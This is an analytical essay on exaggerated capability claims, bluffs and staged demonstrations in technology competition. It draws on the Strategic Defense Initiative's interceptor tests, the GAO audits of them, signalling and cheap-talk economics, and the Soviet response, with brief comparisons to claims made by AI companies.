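# Exaggerated capabilities in AI competition and the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative

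## What it means to exaggerate a capability, and when others should believe a claim

Governments and companies that compete over a technology often announce successes before anyone outside can check them. For example, a defence ministry reports that its interceptor hit a missile in flight, or an AI company says its new model does work that used to need a skilled engineer. Rivals then have to decide whether to spend more, and legislators have to decide whether to continue funding, based on claims made by the party that gains most from being believed.

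An exaggeration is a public claim that a system can do more, or work more reliably, than its maker's own evidence supports. A capability bluff is an exaggeration meant to change what a rival does. Evidence can also be misleading, as in a staged demonstration, where the maker arranges a test or display so that success looks more general, or less assisted, than it was. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a Cold War weapons programme, is a useful comparison for current claims about AI because auditors later searched its records for all three.

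President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on 23 March 1983, in the closing passage of his televised *Address on Defense* (1983). The passage also circulates separately as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983). At the time, the United States relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. Reagan proposed to intercept missiles before they reached American or allied soil, and asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". The General Accounting Office, which audited federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) that spending totalled $30.4 billion through fiscal year 1993. Most of the money went on sensors to find incoming warheads, and on interceptors and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to destroy them. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush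 reduced the goal from stopping a massive Soviet attack to stopping limited strikes. In May 1993 the Secretary of Defense declared the "end of the Star Wars era" and renamed the SDI organisation. By then, nobody had fully demonstrated the technology for the systems it still planned to build.

### Four kinds of misleading claim

People use "exaggeration" for several situations that call for different responses. The plainest is a false claim, in which the speaker reports something that did not happen. For example, the Army said an early interceptor test had achieved target discrimination (telling the real target from other objects), but GAO auditors judged that statement inaccurate in *Strategic Defense Initiative* (September 1992).

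A true claim can also mislead by omission. The Pentagon said that an interceptor had struck its target in a 1984 test, and it had, but GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) records that Congress did not hear that the testers had made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensor to find. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes economic models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie from models in which they can say anything. If speakers can only withhold, a listener can ask which results are missing and assume the worst about them, but if they can lie, even results that look complete may be false.

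People can also exaggerate a capability sincerely. SDI's managers ran simulations of Brilliant Pebbles, a proposed swarm of small interceptors in orbit, and believed the results showed that it would give the protection they wanted if they could design, build and deploy it to work as planned. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (March 1992) objected that the estimates rested on many unproven assumptions. The managers need not have been lying, since their simulations assumed that most of the engineering would succeed.

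Finally, an audience can inflate a claim by itself. In his 1983 speech, Reagan warned that missile defence might not be achieved before the end of the century and that there would be "failures and setbacks", and he ordered only an effort to define a long-term research programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004) described him as declaring his intent to build a missile defence system, though it also noted that about 80 percent of the speech concerned other things. Reagan shares some of the responsibility, since he also spoke of changing the course of human history, but listeners who expected a shield soon had supplied that timing themselves.

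A claim exaggerates a capability if it goes beyond the claimant's evidence, whatever the claimant intended. A sincere overestimate is therefore an exaggeration if the evidence does not support it, though it cannot be a bluff. When an audience reads more into a claim than was stated, the claimant has not exaggerated, and rereading the original statement corrects the mistake.

### Why speakers overstate

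Funders favour programmes that seem to be working, which gives the people who run them a reason to report success. Customers compare advertised performance, and a firm loses sales if it alone publishes its weak results. Good engineers want to work for the leader, so appearing to lead helps with recruitment. A state may deter an attack with defences it does not have if its enemy believes they exist. Whoever claims a result first gains prestige, and often keeps it even if the claim is later corrected.

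Funding is the easiest of these to trace in the SDI record. At the start, the programme's managers planned as though only the pace of the technology would limit them. Between fiscal years 1985 and 1993, Congress gave the programme an average of 29 percent less than the administration requested, and at least 20 percent less every year. GAO called the funding requests and schedules "unrealistic and overly optimistic". Honest forecasting errors usually shrink with experience, but the gap did not shrink much in nine years, which suggests that something else kept the requests high. It might have been ordinary budget haggling, in which everyone asks for more than they expect to get, and even an overly optimistic budget is different from a false test report.

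Deadlines can more directly limit what a maker knows about its own system. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor military aircraft. The programme manager admitted that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing all the testing they could. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one dangerous aerodynamic condition, and that condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Nobody needed to lie for the programme to go ahead with less evidence than its own plan had called for.

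### Why a rival cannot take the speaker's word

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it takes the same money and effort whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a value and a receiver who must act on the sender's report about it. In equilibrium (where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour), the sender divides the possible values into ranges and reveals only which range the true value falls in. Under further assumptions, the report becomes more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

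Suppose, for example, that a developer knows how good its system is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand, and wants a funder to act as though the system were 0.1 better than it is. The funder wants to act on the true value, and both mind a large miss more than a small one. The developer cannot credibly report an exact number, because it would add 0.1 to any number the funder took at face value. But it can credibly say "weak" below 0.3 and "strong" above 0.3. The funder then acts on the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer whose system is exactly at 0.3 wants the funder to act on 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. A developer below 0.3 prefers to say "weak", and one above 0.3 prefers to say "strong". If the developer's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, the dividing line falls to zero, no usable distinction remains,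 and the funder should ignore whatever the developer says.

The interests of military rivals usually differ much more than those of a developer and its funder. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is costly and a negotiated split would save both sides the cost. In his example, two states bargain over $100, and war costs each of them $20. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both would do better with any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. If each is certain it would win, war looks worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these figures, a deal is possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 1.4.

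Rational leaders with the same information should not disagree this badly, so Fearon traces the disagreement to private information, meaning what each side knows about its own forces and its own will to fight. Sharing it would help both sides avoid a war. But each also wants a larger share of the $100, and can get one by seeming stronger or more determined than it is. This is the cheap-talk problem in a case where the two sides have almost no common interest. If a state would accept less whenever its opponent claimed to be strong, every opponent would make that claim, including the weak ones, and the state would learn nothing from it.

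When states are expected to exaggerate, their true claims may be disbelieved too. In July 1914 Russia truthfully warned that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the warnings had little effect on German leaders, who expected Russia to bluster whatever it intended. In 1904 the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances in a war with Russia at fifty-fifty, while Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how good its own army was, but the Russians had no reason to believe such a claim, and Japan could not explain its plans without spoiling them. Fearon uses the case to show that states sometimes conceal strength as well as exaggerate it, so an outsider cannot correct for misrepresentation just by assuming every rival is weaker than it claims.

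*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states competing to build AI far more capable than people. It attributes more of the danger to his other explanation for war, that states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. So even if rivals could get better information about capabilities, it would remove only part of the problem.

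### What makes a signal costly

A speaker can go beyond cheap talk by doing something that would be harder or more expensive for someone who lacked the capability. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked this out for employers who cannot see how productive an applicant is. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without education. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more. Only the more productive workers therefore get the education, and the employer's beliefs turn out to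 be correct. Any threshold between 1 and 2 works in the same way.

A diploma carries information only because education costs the two groups different amounts. If the cost were the same, both groups would study or neither would, however high the cost was. Spence also notes that the same characteristic may work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, since the ability that lowers its cost may have nothing to do with the job.

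Heavy spending is weaker evidence of a capability than it looks. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances among the ways a state can make its statements costly. The more than $30 billion spent on SDI was good evidence that Washington wanted a missile defence, but poor evidence that the defence would work, because research into an interceptor that misses costs about as much as research into one that hits. A flight test against a target that the testers do not control would have been better evidence, since a bad interceptor is more likely to fail it than a good one.

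Some statements carry information even though making them takes no money or effort. Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that making a threat is dangerous because it changes how other states see the speaker's intentions. States know this, so one that threatens anyway is more likely to mean it. This argument is about intentions, and it applies to capabilities only where a boast can provoke an unwelcome reaction. Reputation can also make talk informative. Fearon allows that talk regains some value if the same parties meet often enough in similar situations to make a record of honesty worth keeping. A company that releases a new model every few months, and lets customers use it, has more of a record to protect than a ministry that tests a secret weapon once a year, but it also has more occasions to exaggerate.

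### One claim, two audiences

A claim aimed at a foreign rival also reaches the speaker's own legislators, investors and public. Reagan's speech openly addressed both audiences. He urged viewers to tell their senators and congressmen to keep restoring American military strength, and warned that stopping midway would send a signal of decline "to friends and adversaries alike". Addressing both was harmless in itself, because he wanted them to draw the same conclusion from the same facts.

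Suppose officials want Moscow to believe that an interceptor works better than it does. If they tell Congress the truth in public, Moscow hears it too and the bluff fails, but if they give Congress the same exaggerated account, legislators approve funding based on false information. Telling a few members in secret could avoid this, but only if officials choose to do so and nobody leaks. The Army had a plan to make near misses in its early interceptor tests look like hits in order to deceive the Soviets, and the Defense Department never told Congress about it. When the story came out in 1993, an officer quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* protested that the deception "wasn't designed to deceive Congress". That may well be true, but it would not have protected a senator who saw only the test results from being misled.

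A domestic audience can also make claims more believable. Fearon lists domestic political punishment among the things that make an announcement credible, because a leader who will be punished at home for a false statement has a reason not to make one. The same could hold for an executive who answers to shareholders. But an audience can only punish a false claim it finds out about, so secrecy removes the penalty. Secrecy is most common for military capabilities, where the reasons to bluff are also strong.

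### How far to discount

Discounting a claim means lowering one's belief in it according to how easily the speaker could have made it if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much to believe the claim. Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a capability is real, and that developers announce success 90 percent of the time if they have the capability and 60 percent of the time if they lack it. Out of 100 such developers, 18 of the 20 who have the capability announce success, as do 48 of the 80 who lack it. Since 18 of the 66 announcements are true, an announcement should raise the rival's belief from 20 percent to only 27 percent.

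Suppose a body with nothing to gain from a good result designs, runs and reports an independent test to replace the announcement. A real capability still passes 90 percent of the time, but a fake passes only 5 percent. Then 18 of the 20 real capabilities pass, along with 4 of the 80 fakes, so a pass should raise belief that a capability is real to 18 out of 22, or 82 percent. The table adds two variations on the announcement.

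| Evidence | How often it appears if the capability is real | How often it appears if it is not | Belief afterwards, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Announcement that a real capability always produces | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| Announcement by a more careful developer | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Independent test | 90% | 5% | 82% |

Making success certain for a real system adds two percentage points, while halving the rate of false announcements adds sixteen. The false-pass rate, the share of fakes that would have produced the same evidence, therefore matters more than how impressive the success looks. A spectacular display is better evidence than a dull one only if it would have been harder to fake. Staged demonstrations exploit this because the audience sees the same hit or score, but not the arrangements that made a weaker system more likely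 to achieve it.

The 60 percent does not distinguish developers who lie from those who sincerely overestimate their systems. Both add to the rate of false announcements, and a rival deciding whether to believe a claim need not know which kind it faces. The rival does need to decide what counts as a "real" capability before evaluating the claim. A test of whether an interceptor can hit one known target on a clear day may have a very low false-pass rate for that ability but a high one for the ability to stop an actual attack.

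Silence is also evidence. On these figures, 2 of the 20 real developers and 32 of the 80 others say nothing, so a rival that hears no announcement should lower its belief that a developer has the capability from 20 percent to about 6 percent. This inference fails when capable parties have a reason to hide, as Japan did in 1904. If only 40 percent of those with the capability announced it, compared with 60 percent of those without it, an announcement should lower belief from 20 percent to 14 percent.

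A rival may still respond to a claim it mostly disbelieves. Suppose responding costs one unit and fully averts the loss from being caught unprepared by a real capability. A rival that thinks the claim is 27 percent likely to be true should respond if that loss would be more than about 3.7 units. At 20 percent, its estimate before the announcement, the loss had to be more than 5. The bare announcement therefore changes the decision only for rivals whose loss would fall between those two figures. With the independent test, the threshold drops to about 1.2 units, and most rivals would respond.

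The one unit may be an underestimate, though. Scharre argued in 2021 that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race, but that the perception of a race could by itself lead armed forces to cut corners on testing and field unsafe systems. A rival that rushes in response to a claim takes on this extra accident risk even if the claim is false.

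## The Strategic Defense Initiative tests and what Congress was told

Outsiders can rarely check claims about secret weapons, but the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the SDI programme's own records on its interceptor tests and published its findings in 1992 and 1994. In the 1994 report, it concluded that a June 1984 hit, which the Army had famously been accused of faking, was real. The 1992 report covered less dramatic matters, such as whether a protective cover had worked, and found more problems.

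### How the June 1984 test worked

The accusation concerned the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four Army flight tests over the Pacific in 1983 and 1984. Earlier American interceptors carried nuclear warheads because nobody could steer them accurately enough to rely on a direct hit. In July 1962, according to GAO's history of the programme, a Zeus interceptor made the first intercept of an intercontinental missile's warhead just by coming within killing range of it. The Army began planning the Homing Overlay Experiment in 1976, seven years before Reagan's speech. GAO later wrote that the Army wanted to know whether an interceptor with a heat-detecting infrared sensor could find a target representative of a Soviet warhead, track it and steer itself into a collision.

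*The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by the Army's historians in The Eagle, describes the sequence. The Army launched a dummy warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California towards Kwajalein Atoll, about 4,500 miles away. Radars detected it, and the Army launched the interceptor from Kwajalein about 20 minutes into the warhead's flight. Once above the atmosphere, the interceptor's computer predicted where the target would be and pointed the sensor there. After the sensor found the target, software refined the estimate of its path and determined which object in view was the real one. Just before impact, the interceptor unfurled a 13-foot net of metal spokes. The interceptor and the warhead collided more than 100 nautical miles up, at a combined speed of more than four miles per second.

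The interceptor missed on its first three flights but hit its target on 10 June 1984. Radar, optical sensors on Kwajalein and an instrumented aircraft all confirmed that the target was destroyed. But these observations did not establish what destroyed it, and people began to dispute the cause nine years later.

### The accusation of August 1993

In August 1993 the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that the hit in the 1984 test was faked. Officials had allegedly rigged the test and falsified other data under a deception programme approved by Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense from 1981 to 1987. The programme was aimed at Moscow, but the sources said the false data also reached Congress and helped persuade it to provide more money. "The hit looked beautiful, so Congress didn't ask questions," one scientist said. The sources also credited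 the deception with drawing out heavy Soviet spending, a separate claim that needs Soviet evidence.

The test was allegedly rigged with a radio beacon. The Independent quoted one of the four, a Pentagon scientist, as saying "We rigged the test", and reported the allegation that beacons had guaranteed the two missiles would meet. In the most detailed version, the target carried a beacon and the interceptor carried a receiver, so the interceptor could follow the signal to the target. If so, the test provided no evidence that infrared homing worked.

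Les Aspin, then secretary of defense, had ordered an investigation by 19 August. Weinberger at first declined to confirm or deny that he had approved any deception, then denied that anyone had faked the test (both statements are in The Independent's *Test inquiry*, 1993). Many commentators did not wait for the investigation's findings. Tirman (1993), a long-standing opponent of SDI who had co-written two books against it, wrote in *A Big Hoax to Match a Big Lie* that the hoaxes had worked and that Congress had spent $30 billion as a result. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion piece *Reagan's Strategic Deception Initiative* treated the rigging as proven and remarked on how little it had surprised the public. *SDI* (1993), published in the journal Arms Control Today in November, also described the rigging as fact.

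Another opinion piece, The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test*, collected some good arguments from the programme's defenders. Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan defence official, said that the interceptor had no receiver, and that any signal from the target was too weak and of the wrong type to guide it. Officials said the beacons were for range safety. Daniel Graham, a retired general and missile defence advocate, pointed out that homing on a radio signal would have required a different guidance system that worked perfectly the first time. He added that many engineers at Lockheed, the contractor, would have had to join in the fakery.

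Graham's argument counts heavily against the beacon story, since it is hard to keep that many people quiet for nine years. It counts much less against simpler tricks, such as blowing up the target as the interceptor flew past, which only a handful of people would need to know about. Weinberger's argument was weaker. He said there was no reason to deceive Moscow because "They knew what we were doing", which assumes that Moscow knew how well the tests had gone. Army officials strenuously denied rigging the test, but they admitted to Aviation Week (1993) that some of what they did in it could have been misconstrued.

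An anonymous accusation is also weak evidence, because a source nobody can identify risks little by being wrong. Four sources are better than one, but less so if they worked together and had heard the same story. Readers in the autumn of 1993 had claims from former officials on both sides but no test data, and most seem to have decided whom to believe based on what they already thought of SDI.

### What GAO found in July 1994

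GAO investigated the case for the chairman of a Senate subcommittee. It asked what deception plan had existed, whether the interceptor and the target had collided, whether the interceptor had a hidden guidance system, whether the target and its infrared emissions were appropriate, and whether the Army and the Defense Department had described the result accurately.

The Army did plan to pass off near misses as hits, and Congress never heard about it. GAO found that the plan was meant to influence arms control talks as well as Soviet perceptions. It covered the first two flights and would have mattered only if the interceptor had come close to the target. The plan did not affect the outcome of either flight, and the department dropped it before the third, so the Army prepared a bluff about its capabilities but never faked a hit. Some of the deception hardware stayed on the target, but GAO found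 that it did not interfere with the interceptor's normal performance.

The June 1984 hit was also real. GAO analysed the test data and agreed with the Army that the two objects had collided. It also found that the collision, not an explosive charge, had destroyed the target. The records showed that the interceptor's own infrared sensor had guided its final manoeuvres, without help from a homing beacon on the target. The Army's historians, in The Eagle, quote the investigators as saying, as Gaffney had, that the target carried a radar beacon for tracking it from the ground and that the interceptor had no receiver for it.

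Honest people could have got this wrong. Someone who knew that there was a secret plan to fake hits, that parts of the equipment were still on the target, and that the target carried a beacon could have concluded that the test was rigged. Secrecy kept anyone who knew only part of the story from checking it against the rest. This explanation is a guess about the four officials, who may have had other reasons, but it fits the Army's admission that its actions were open to misreading.

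GAO also thought the testers had acted reasonably in enhancing the target's infrared visibility, given how uncertain the engineers were about the sensor. It concluded that the Army and the department had not misrepresented the interceptor's performance, although Congress had not been told about the enhancement.

That conclusion makes sense if "performance" means what the interceptor did. The Army correctly said that the interceptor had found the target with its own sensor and destroyed it by collision, but Congress lacked information about the test conditions. The test was therefore staged in the sense that its success looked less assisted than it was, although the hit was genuine and the engineers had a good reason for the assistance.

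Each side could cite part of these findings. *Star Wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive Soviets* (1994), a wire story in Stars and Stripes, opened with the deception programme, then said that the inquiry had directly contradicted the four accusers about the June 1984 test. The Army's 2007 article complained that newspapers had widely failed to report GAO's conclusions, but it left out the deception plan and the enhanced target. Anyone relying on that article alone would think that nobody had ever planned to fake a hit, whereas the 1993 headlines alone would suggest that the Army had faked the one in June 1984.

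### What hitting an enhanced target proves

The June 1984 flight was the first test to show that an interceptor could destroy a warhead without a nuclear explosion. Although the target was enhanced to appear brighter, the interceptor still had to calculate a collision course, correct it in flight and arrive within a few feet of the right place.

A hit on an enhanced target does not prove that the sensor would have found an ordinary warhead in time. In space, the infrared signal reaching a sensor falls with the square of the distance, so a target four times as bright can be detected at roughly twice the range. Suppose a sensor detects an enhanced target at 200 miles and an ordinary one at 100 miles. At a closing speed of four miles per second, the interceptor has 50 seconds to correct its course towards the enhanced target but only 25 seconds for the ordinary one. These distances are invented,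 but they show why detection and steering are hard to separate, because an interceptor that detects its target late has less time to correct its course and must turn more sharply.

A real attack would also involve steps that a test can leave out or make easy. Suppose an interceptor has to detect the warhead, distinguish it from decoys and steer into it, with an independent 80 percent chance of success at each step. It would stop about 51 percent of warheads. In a test where the first two steps were nearly certain, it would succeed about 80 percent of the time, so a senator who expected the same rate in a real attack would overestimate the defence by more than half.

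Four flights are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. If they count as repeated trials of the same machine, one hit in four is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. They were not exactly repeated trials, because engineers learn from each failure. The June 1984 interceptor was probably better than the first one flown, but it flew only once.

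Enhancing the target was still legitimate. If an interceptor misses a dim target, the engineers may not know whether the sensor or the steering was at fault, so starting with an easy target is a sensible way to learn. But Congress had to decide whether to pay for a defence against Soviet missiles, which was a different question. If Congress had been told in one sentence that the testers had made the target easier to see, a senator could have distinguished the two questions.

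### The seven flights that GAO reviewed in 1992

In September 1992, almost a year before the New York Times story, GAO published a broader check of SDI's test claims. It covered the seven flight tests of experimental interceptors between January 1990 and March 1992. The interceptors were meant to destroy missiles by hitting them at speeds of up to 30,000 miles per hour, as part of a planned layered defence. Brilliant Pebbles, the small interceptors in orbit, would attack first. A ground-based interceptor would then attack whatever was left above the atmosphere, and another would attack warheads that had re-entered it.

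The SDI organisation claimed that five of the seven flights succeeded and two failed. GAO concluded that the organisation had inaccurately described some results of four of the seven.

| Flight | What the programme claimed | GAO's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| KITE, first flight | The shroud protecting the sensor's window was effective, and the window's cooling system worked | Wrong about the shroud, right about the cooling |
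| KITE, second flight | The flight failed because of an explosion at ignition | Accurate |
| ERIS, first flight | The flight met the goals of its test plan and achieved target discrimination | Right about the goals, wrong about discrimination |
| ERIS, second flight | The interceptor missed its target, for reasons the Army gave | Accurate |
| LEAP | The flight achieved its goals, and the programme gave figures for altitude and target position | Right about the goals, wrong about altitude and target position |
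| Brilliant Pebbles, first flight | The flight failed because of a malfunction in transmitting information | Accurate |
| Brilliant Pebbles, second flight | The flight was 90 percent successful | Overstated |

KITE tested parts for an interceptor, including the shroud. LEAP was an attempt to build the smallest and lightest interceptor possible. ERIS was an experimental version of the ground-based interceptor that would work above the atmosphere.

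GAO accepted the programme's account of all three flights that went badly, and every inaccuracy concerned a flight that had gone at least partly well. Officials overstated what these flights had achieved, but they do not seem to have hidden explosions or invented hits. The programme's tally of five successes and two failures also looks generous, because three flights in the table failed outright or missed. The programme presumably counted the second ERIS flight as a success even though it missed its target, perhaps because the flight had other goals.

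The first ERIS flight met the goals in its test plan, but the Army also claimed that the interceptor had discriminated the target from decoys, a claim GAO rejected. Discrimination had been one of the hard problems in missile defence since the late 1950s, when the Pentagon set up Project Defender partly to study it. An attacker can release decoys along with its warheads, and an interceptor that cannot tell them apart may hit a decoy instead. Hitting a target showed that the machinery worked, but discrimination would have suggested that it might also work against an enemy trying to defeat it. The discrimination claim therefore mattered more to anyone deciding whether to build the system.

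The claim that a Brilliant Pebbles flight was 90 percent successful was based on test objectives that the SDI organisation had reduced. In an invented example, if a team plans a flight with 20 objectives, drops 10 of them before launch and achieves 9 of the rest, the flight is 90 percent successful against the new plan but 45 percent successful against the old one. A listener who hears only "90 percent" will assume that just 10 percent of the work is left.

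GAO also rejected two related claims, that increasingly sophisticated Brilliant Pebbles tests had succeeded and that the first phase of testing was complete. The programme had never tested the software for tracking targets, which an interceptor depends on, and had never run the more difficult daytime tests. GAO recorded that in 1993 the Defense Department moved Brilliant Pebbles from a programme meant to produce a weapon back to one for developing technology, and cut its planned funding. The move shows that the system was still far from finished, but it followed a general shift in priorities after the Cold War, so it does not show that the test claims had misled anyone.

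The Army's historians used a similar percentage for the Homing Overlay Experiment. In a 2007 article, they described the three flights that missed as "not completely successful" but wrote that these flights had provided 90 percent of the required data. That may be right, and the data probably helped the fourth flight. But the percentage measures only the data collected, and none of the three flights did what the experiment was meant to do.

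SDI officials disputed most of GAO's 1992 findings, according to Aviation Week (1992), and they may have been right about some. The four inaccuracies are also not equally serious. An error about altitude in the LEAP test matters far less than a false claim of discrimination, but both count equally in the "four out of seven" figure. If only the ERIS and Brilliant Pebbles claims are serious, the programme seriously overstated two of the seven flights.

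Even so, these ordinary tests are stronger evidence of exaggeration than the June 1984 hit. The record may overrepresent minor offences, because a successful fake would leave fewer traces than a careless press statement. But GAO uncovered a deception plan that the Defense Department had kept from Congress for a decade, along with what remained of the hardware, and it still found that the hit was genuine. Investigators who could find the plan would probably have found a faked collision too.

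Exaggerating what a modest test showed is also easier than faking a test. Nobody has to build secret hardware or swear engineers to silence, and the people doing it may not think of it as deception. An official who drops half the objectives for good technical reasons and then reports the score on the rest has not written anything false. Rivals and legislators will therefore probably encounter exaggerated claims more often than faked tests, and they will not detect the exaggeration by asking the usual question of whether the test was faked.

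### How GAO checked the claims

GAO could settle these disputes because it had access to test data and records that outsiders did not. In the 1994 case, it used them to decide between explanations that looked the same from the ground, such as a collision and an explosive charge. For its 1992 findings, it compared what each flight was planned to do, what it did, and what officials told others about it. The first ERIS flight did what the plan called for, but the public claim about it did not match the result.

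The written plan is a good standard because the programme's own engineers set it, so officials can't easily complain that the auditors asked for too much. But a flight that was supposed to do very little can meet every goal, and a programme can do better against its plan by lowering the goals before launch. To notice such a change, as GAO did with Brilliant Pebbles, an auditor needs the earlier plan as well as the final one. A legislator questioning an AI company could likewise ask for the evaluation plan as it stood before testing began.

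Auditors can disagree about how to judge a test, as a later dispute shows. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reviewed a 1997 flight test of a sensor that Boeing had designed for a national missile defence. Ghoshroy, who had worked on a related review at GAO, later criticised how the agency had handled it, arguing that the test should have been judged partly on the sensor's detection range and its probability of detecting a target. GAO replied that this was the first test of one component, meant mainly to see whether the sensor could operate in space and to collect data for later analysis.

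GAO's answer is fair to the engineers, whose test should not be judged a failure for missing goals they never set. Ghoshroy's standard is closer to what someone would want to know before paying for a defence. An audit can use both standards if it says which one it is applying. Both are needed to judge the 1984 test, because the enhanced target was reasonable for an experiment but did not show how well the sensor would detect a real warhead.

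The checks also came late. GAO published its 1992 review between six months and more than two and a half years after the flights it covered. The agency settled the question of the June 1984 hit ten years after the test and eleven months after the accusation. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed and the SDI organisation had a new name. A legislator who has to vote this year cannot use a check that comes years later, though officials who expect an audit in ten years still have some reason to be careful now.

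### Whether the claims brought in money

Tirman blamed the alleged hoax for the full $30 billion, and members of Congress worried in 1994 that statements about the test had laid a faulty foundation for that investment. The original accusation involved about a hundredth as much money. According to the Los Angeles Times, scientists on the project said that officials had rigged the test to secure hundreds of millions of dollars.

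The spending record does not fit the larger version well. Of the $30.4 billion, about $7.4 billion was spent on kinetic energy weapons, the category for interceptors that destroy by collision. Another $7.9 billion was spent on sensors, and much of that would have supported interceptors too. But the programme also spent billions on lasers and other directed-energy weapons, and a hit by an Army interceptor did not show whether those would work.

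Congress was also less impressed than the accusation implies. In the months after the June 1984 hit, it cut the administration's request for fiscal year 1985, and it cut every later request too. Over the nine years to 1993, the cuts averaged 29 percent, or about $12 billion in total, and the largest was 36 percent. Legislators were evidently discounting what they heard, or had other uses for the money.

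Congress might have cut more if the interceptor had missed a fourth time, since opponents could then have cited four straight failures and supporters would have had no success to point to. The funding figures cannot rule that out. But GAO found that the hit was real, so any funding it brought in came from a true result that Congress heard about without being told the test conditions.

The same figures also cannot show how much the inflated claims of 1990 to 1992 helped the programme. The correction came too late to save much money. When GAO reported in September 1992 that the SDI organisation had overstated its flight tests, Congress had already approved eight of the nine annual budgets that made up the $30.4 billion.

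## How the Soviet Union responded

The inflated claims about SDI reached Congress, but their first intended audience was Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times, the four unnamed officials who accused the Army of faking its 1984 test said the deception had also fooled the Soviets and helped persuade them to spend tens of billions of dollars on countering the American programme. Soviet documents that came to light after the Cold War suggest instead that Soviet scientists doubted the programme early on, and that Soviet weapons makers used it anyway to get approval for their own projects.

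### The case that the bluff worked

People better placed than the four officials have also said that SDI hurt the Soviet Union. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, reportedly called it "the greatest sting operation in history". In 1993 he said he had asked Vladimir Lukin, a former chair of the Soviet parliament's foreign relations committee, what part American security policy, and SDI in particular, had played in the Soviet Union's end. According to *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993), Lukin answered, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge". Even *A Credible Defense* (1993), a Christian Science Monitor editorial that attacked the alleged test-rigging, said the American build-up of the 1980s had undoubtedly helped drive Moscow into spending it could not sustain.

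Benford (2014), who took part in the bluffing, wrote in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* that he and others took an optimistic message about SDI to Soviet scientists in 1983 and 1984. He hinted at capabilities that the Soviets lacked, "partly smoke and mirrors, partly quite solid". The aim was to project confidence and build SDI into a bargaining chip that Washington could trade for more important Soviet concessions. Benford thinks that American technical credibility helped to set off the Soviet reforms of the later 1980s.

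The introduction to *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, an article by SDI's first chief scientist, Gerold Yonas, says he always felt that SDI had played some role in ending the Cold War. But in the article itself, Yonas concludes that the Cold War was ending on its own and that SDI stood in the way of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons. He knew how little the programme had achieved by 1986, and he compared the idea that it brought down the Soviet Union to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. He also rejected McFarlane's description, saying that as far as he knew "there was no sting, there was no plan".

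But Yonas did find evidence of alarm in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader from 1985, met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986. Before the meeting, his advisers told him that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind in research on space-based missile defence and that the Americans wanted a defence that would let through at most 0.1 percent of attacking missiles. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced that America already had a successful SDI technology.

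Soviet alarm about SDI does not prove that the program bankrupted the Soviet Union. The Soviet government could have feared SDI without spending much to counter it, or raised military spending mostly for other reasons. Determining whether SDI raised Soviet spending, and by how much, requires knowing what Soviet officials approved and when.

### What Soviet scientists concluded

The most detailed account is *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), by Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces. It draws mainly on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990.

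Moscow publicly condemned Reagan's speech at once but did very little behind the scenes. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production, had about 20 meetings on its agenda for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned the American initiative. Washington did not formally establish SDI until 1984, so Moscow did not yet have much to respond to.

Shortly after the speech, the commission asked a group of scientists, officers and industry representatives to evaluate directed-energy weapons. Evgeny Velikhov, a plasma physicist who later advised Gorbachev on arms control, chaired the group. Its main conclusion was that neither side was likely to deploy even prototypes of such weapons before about 2000.

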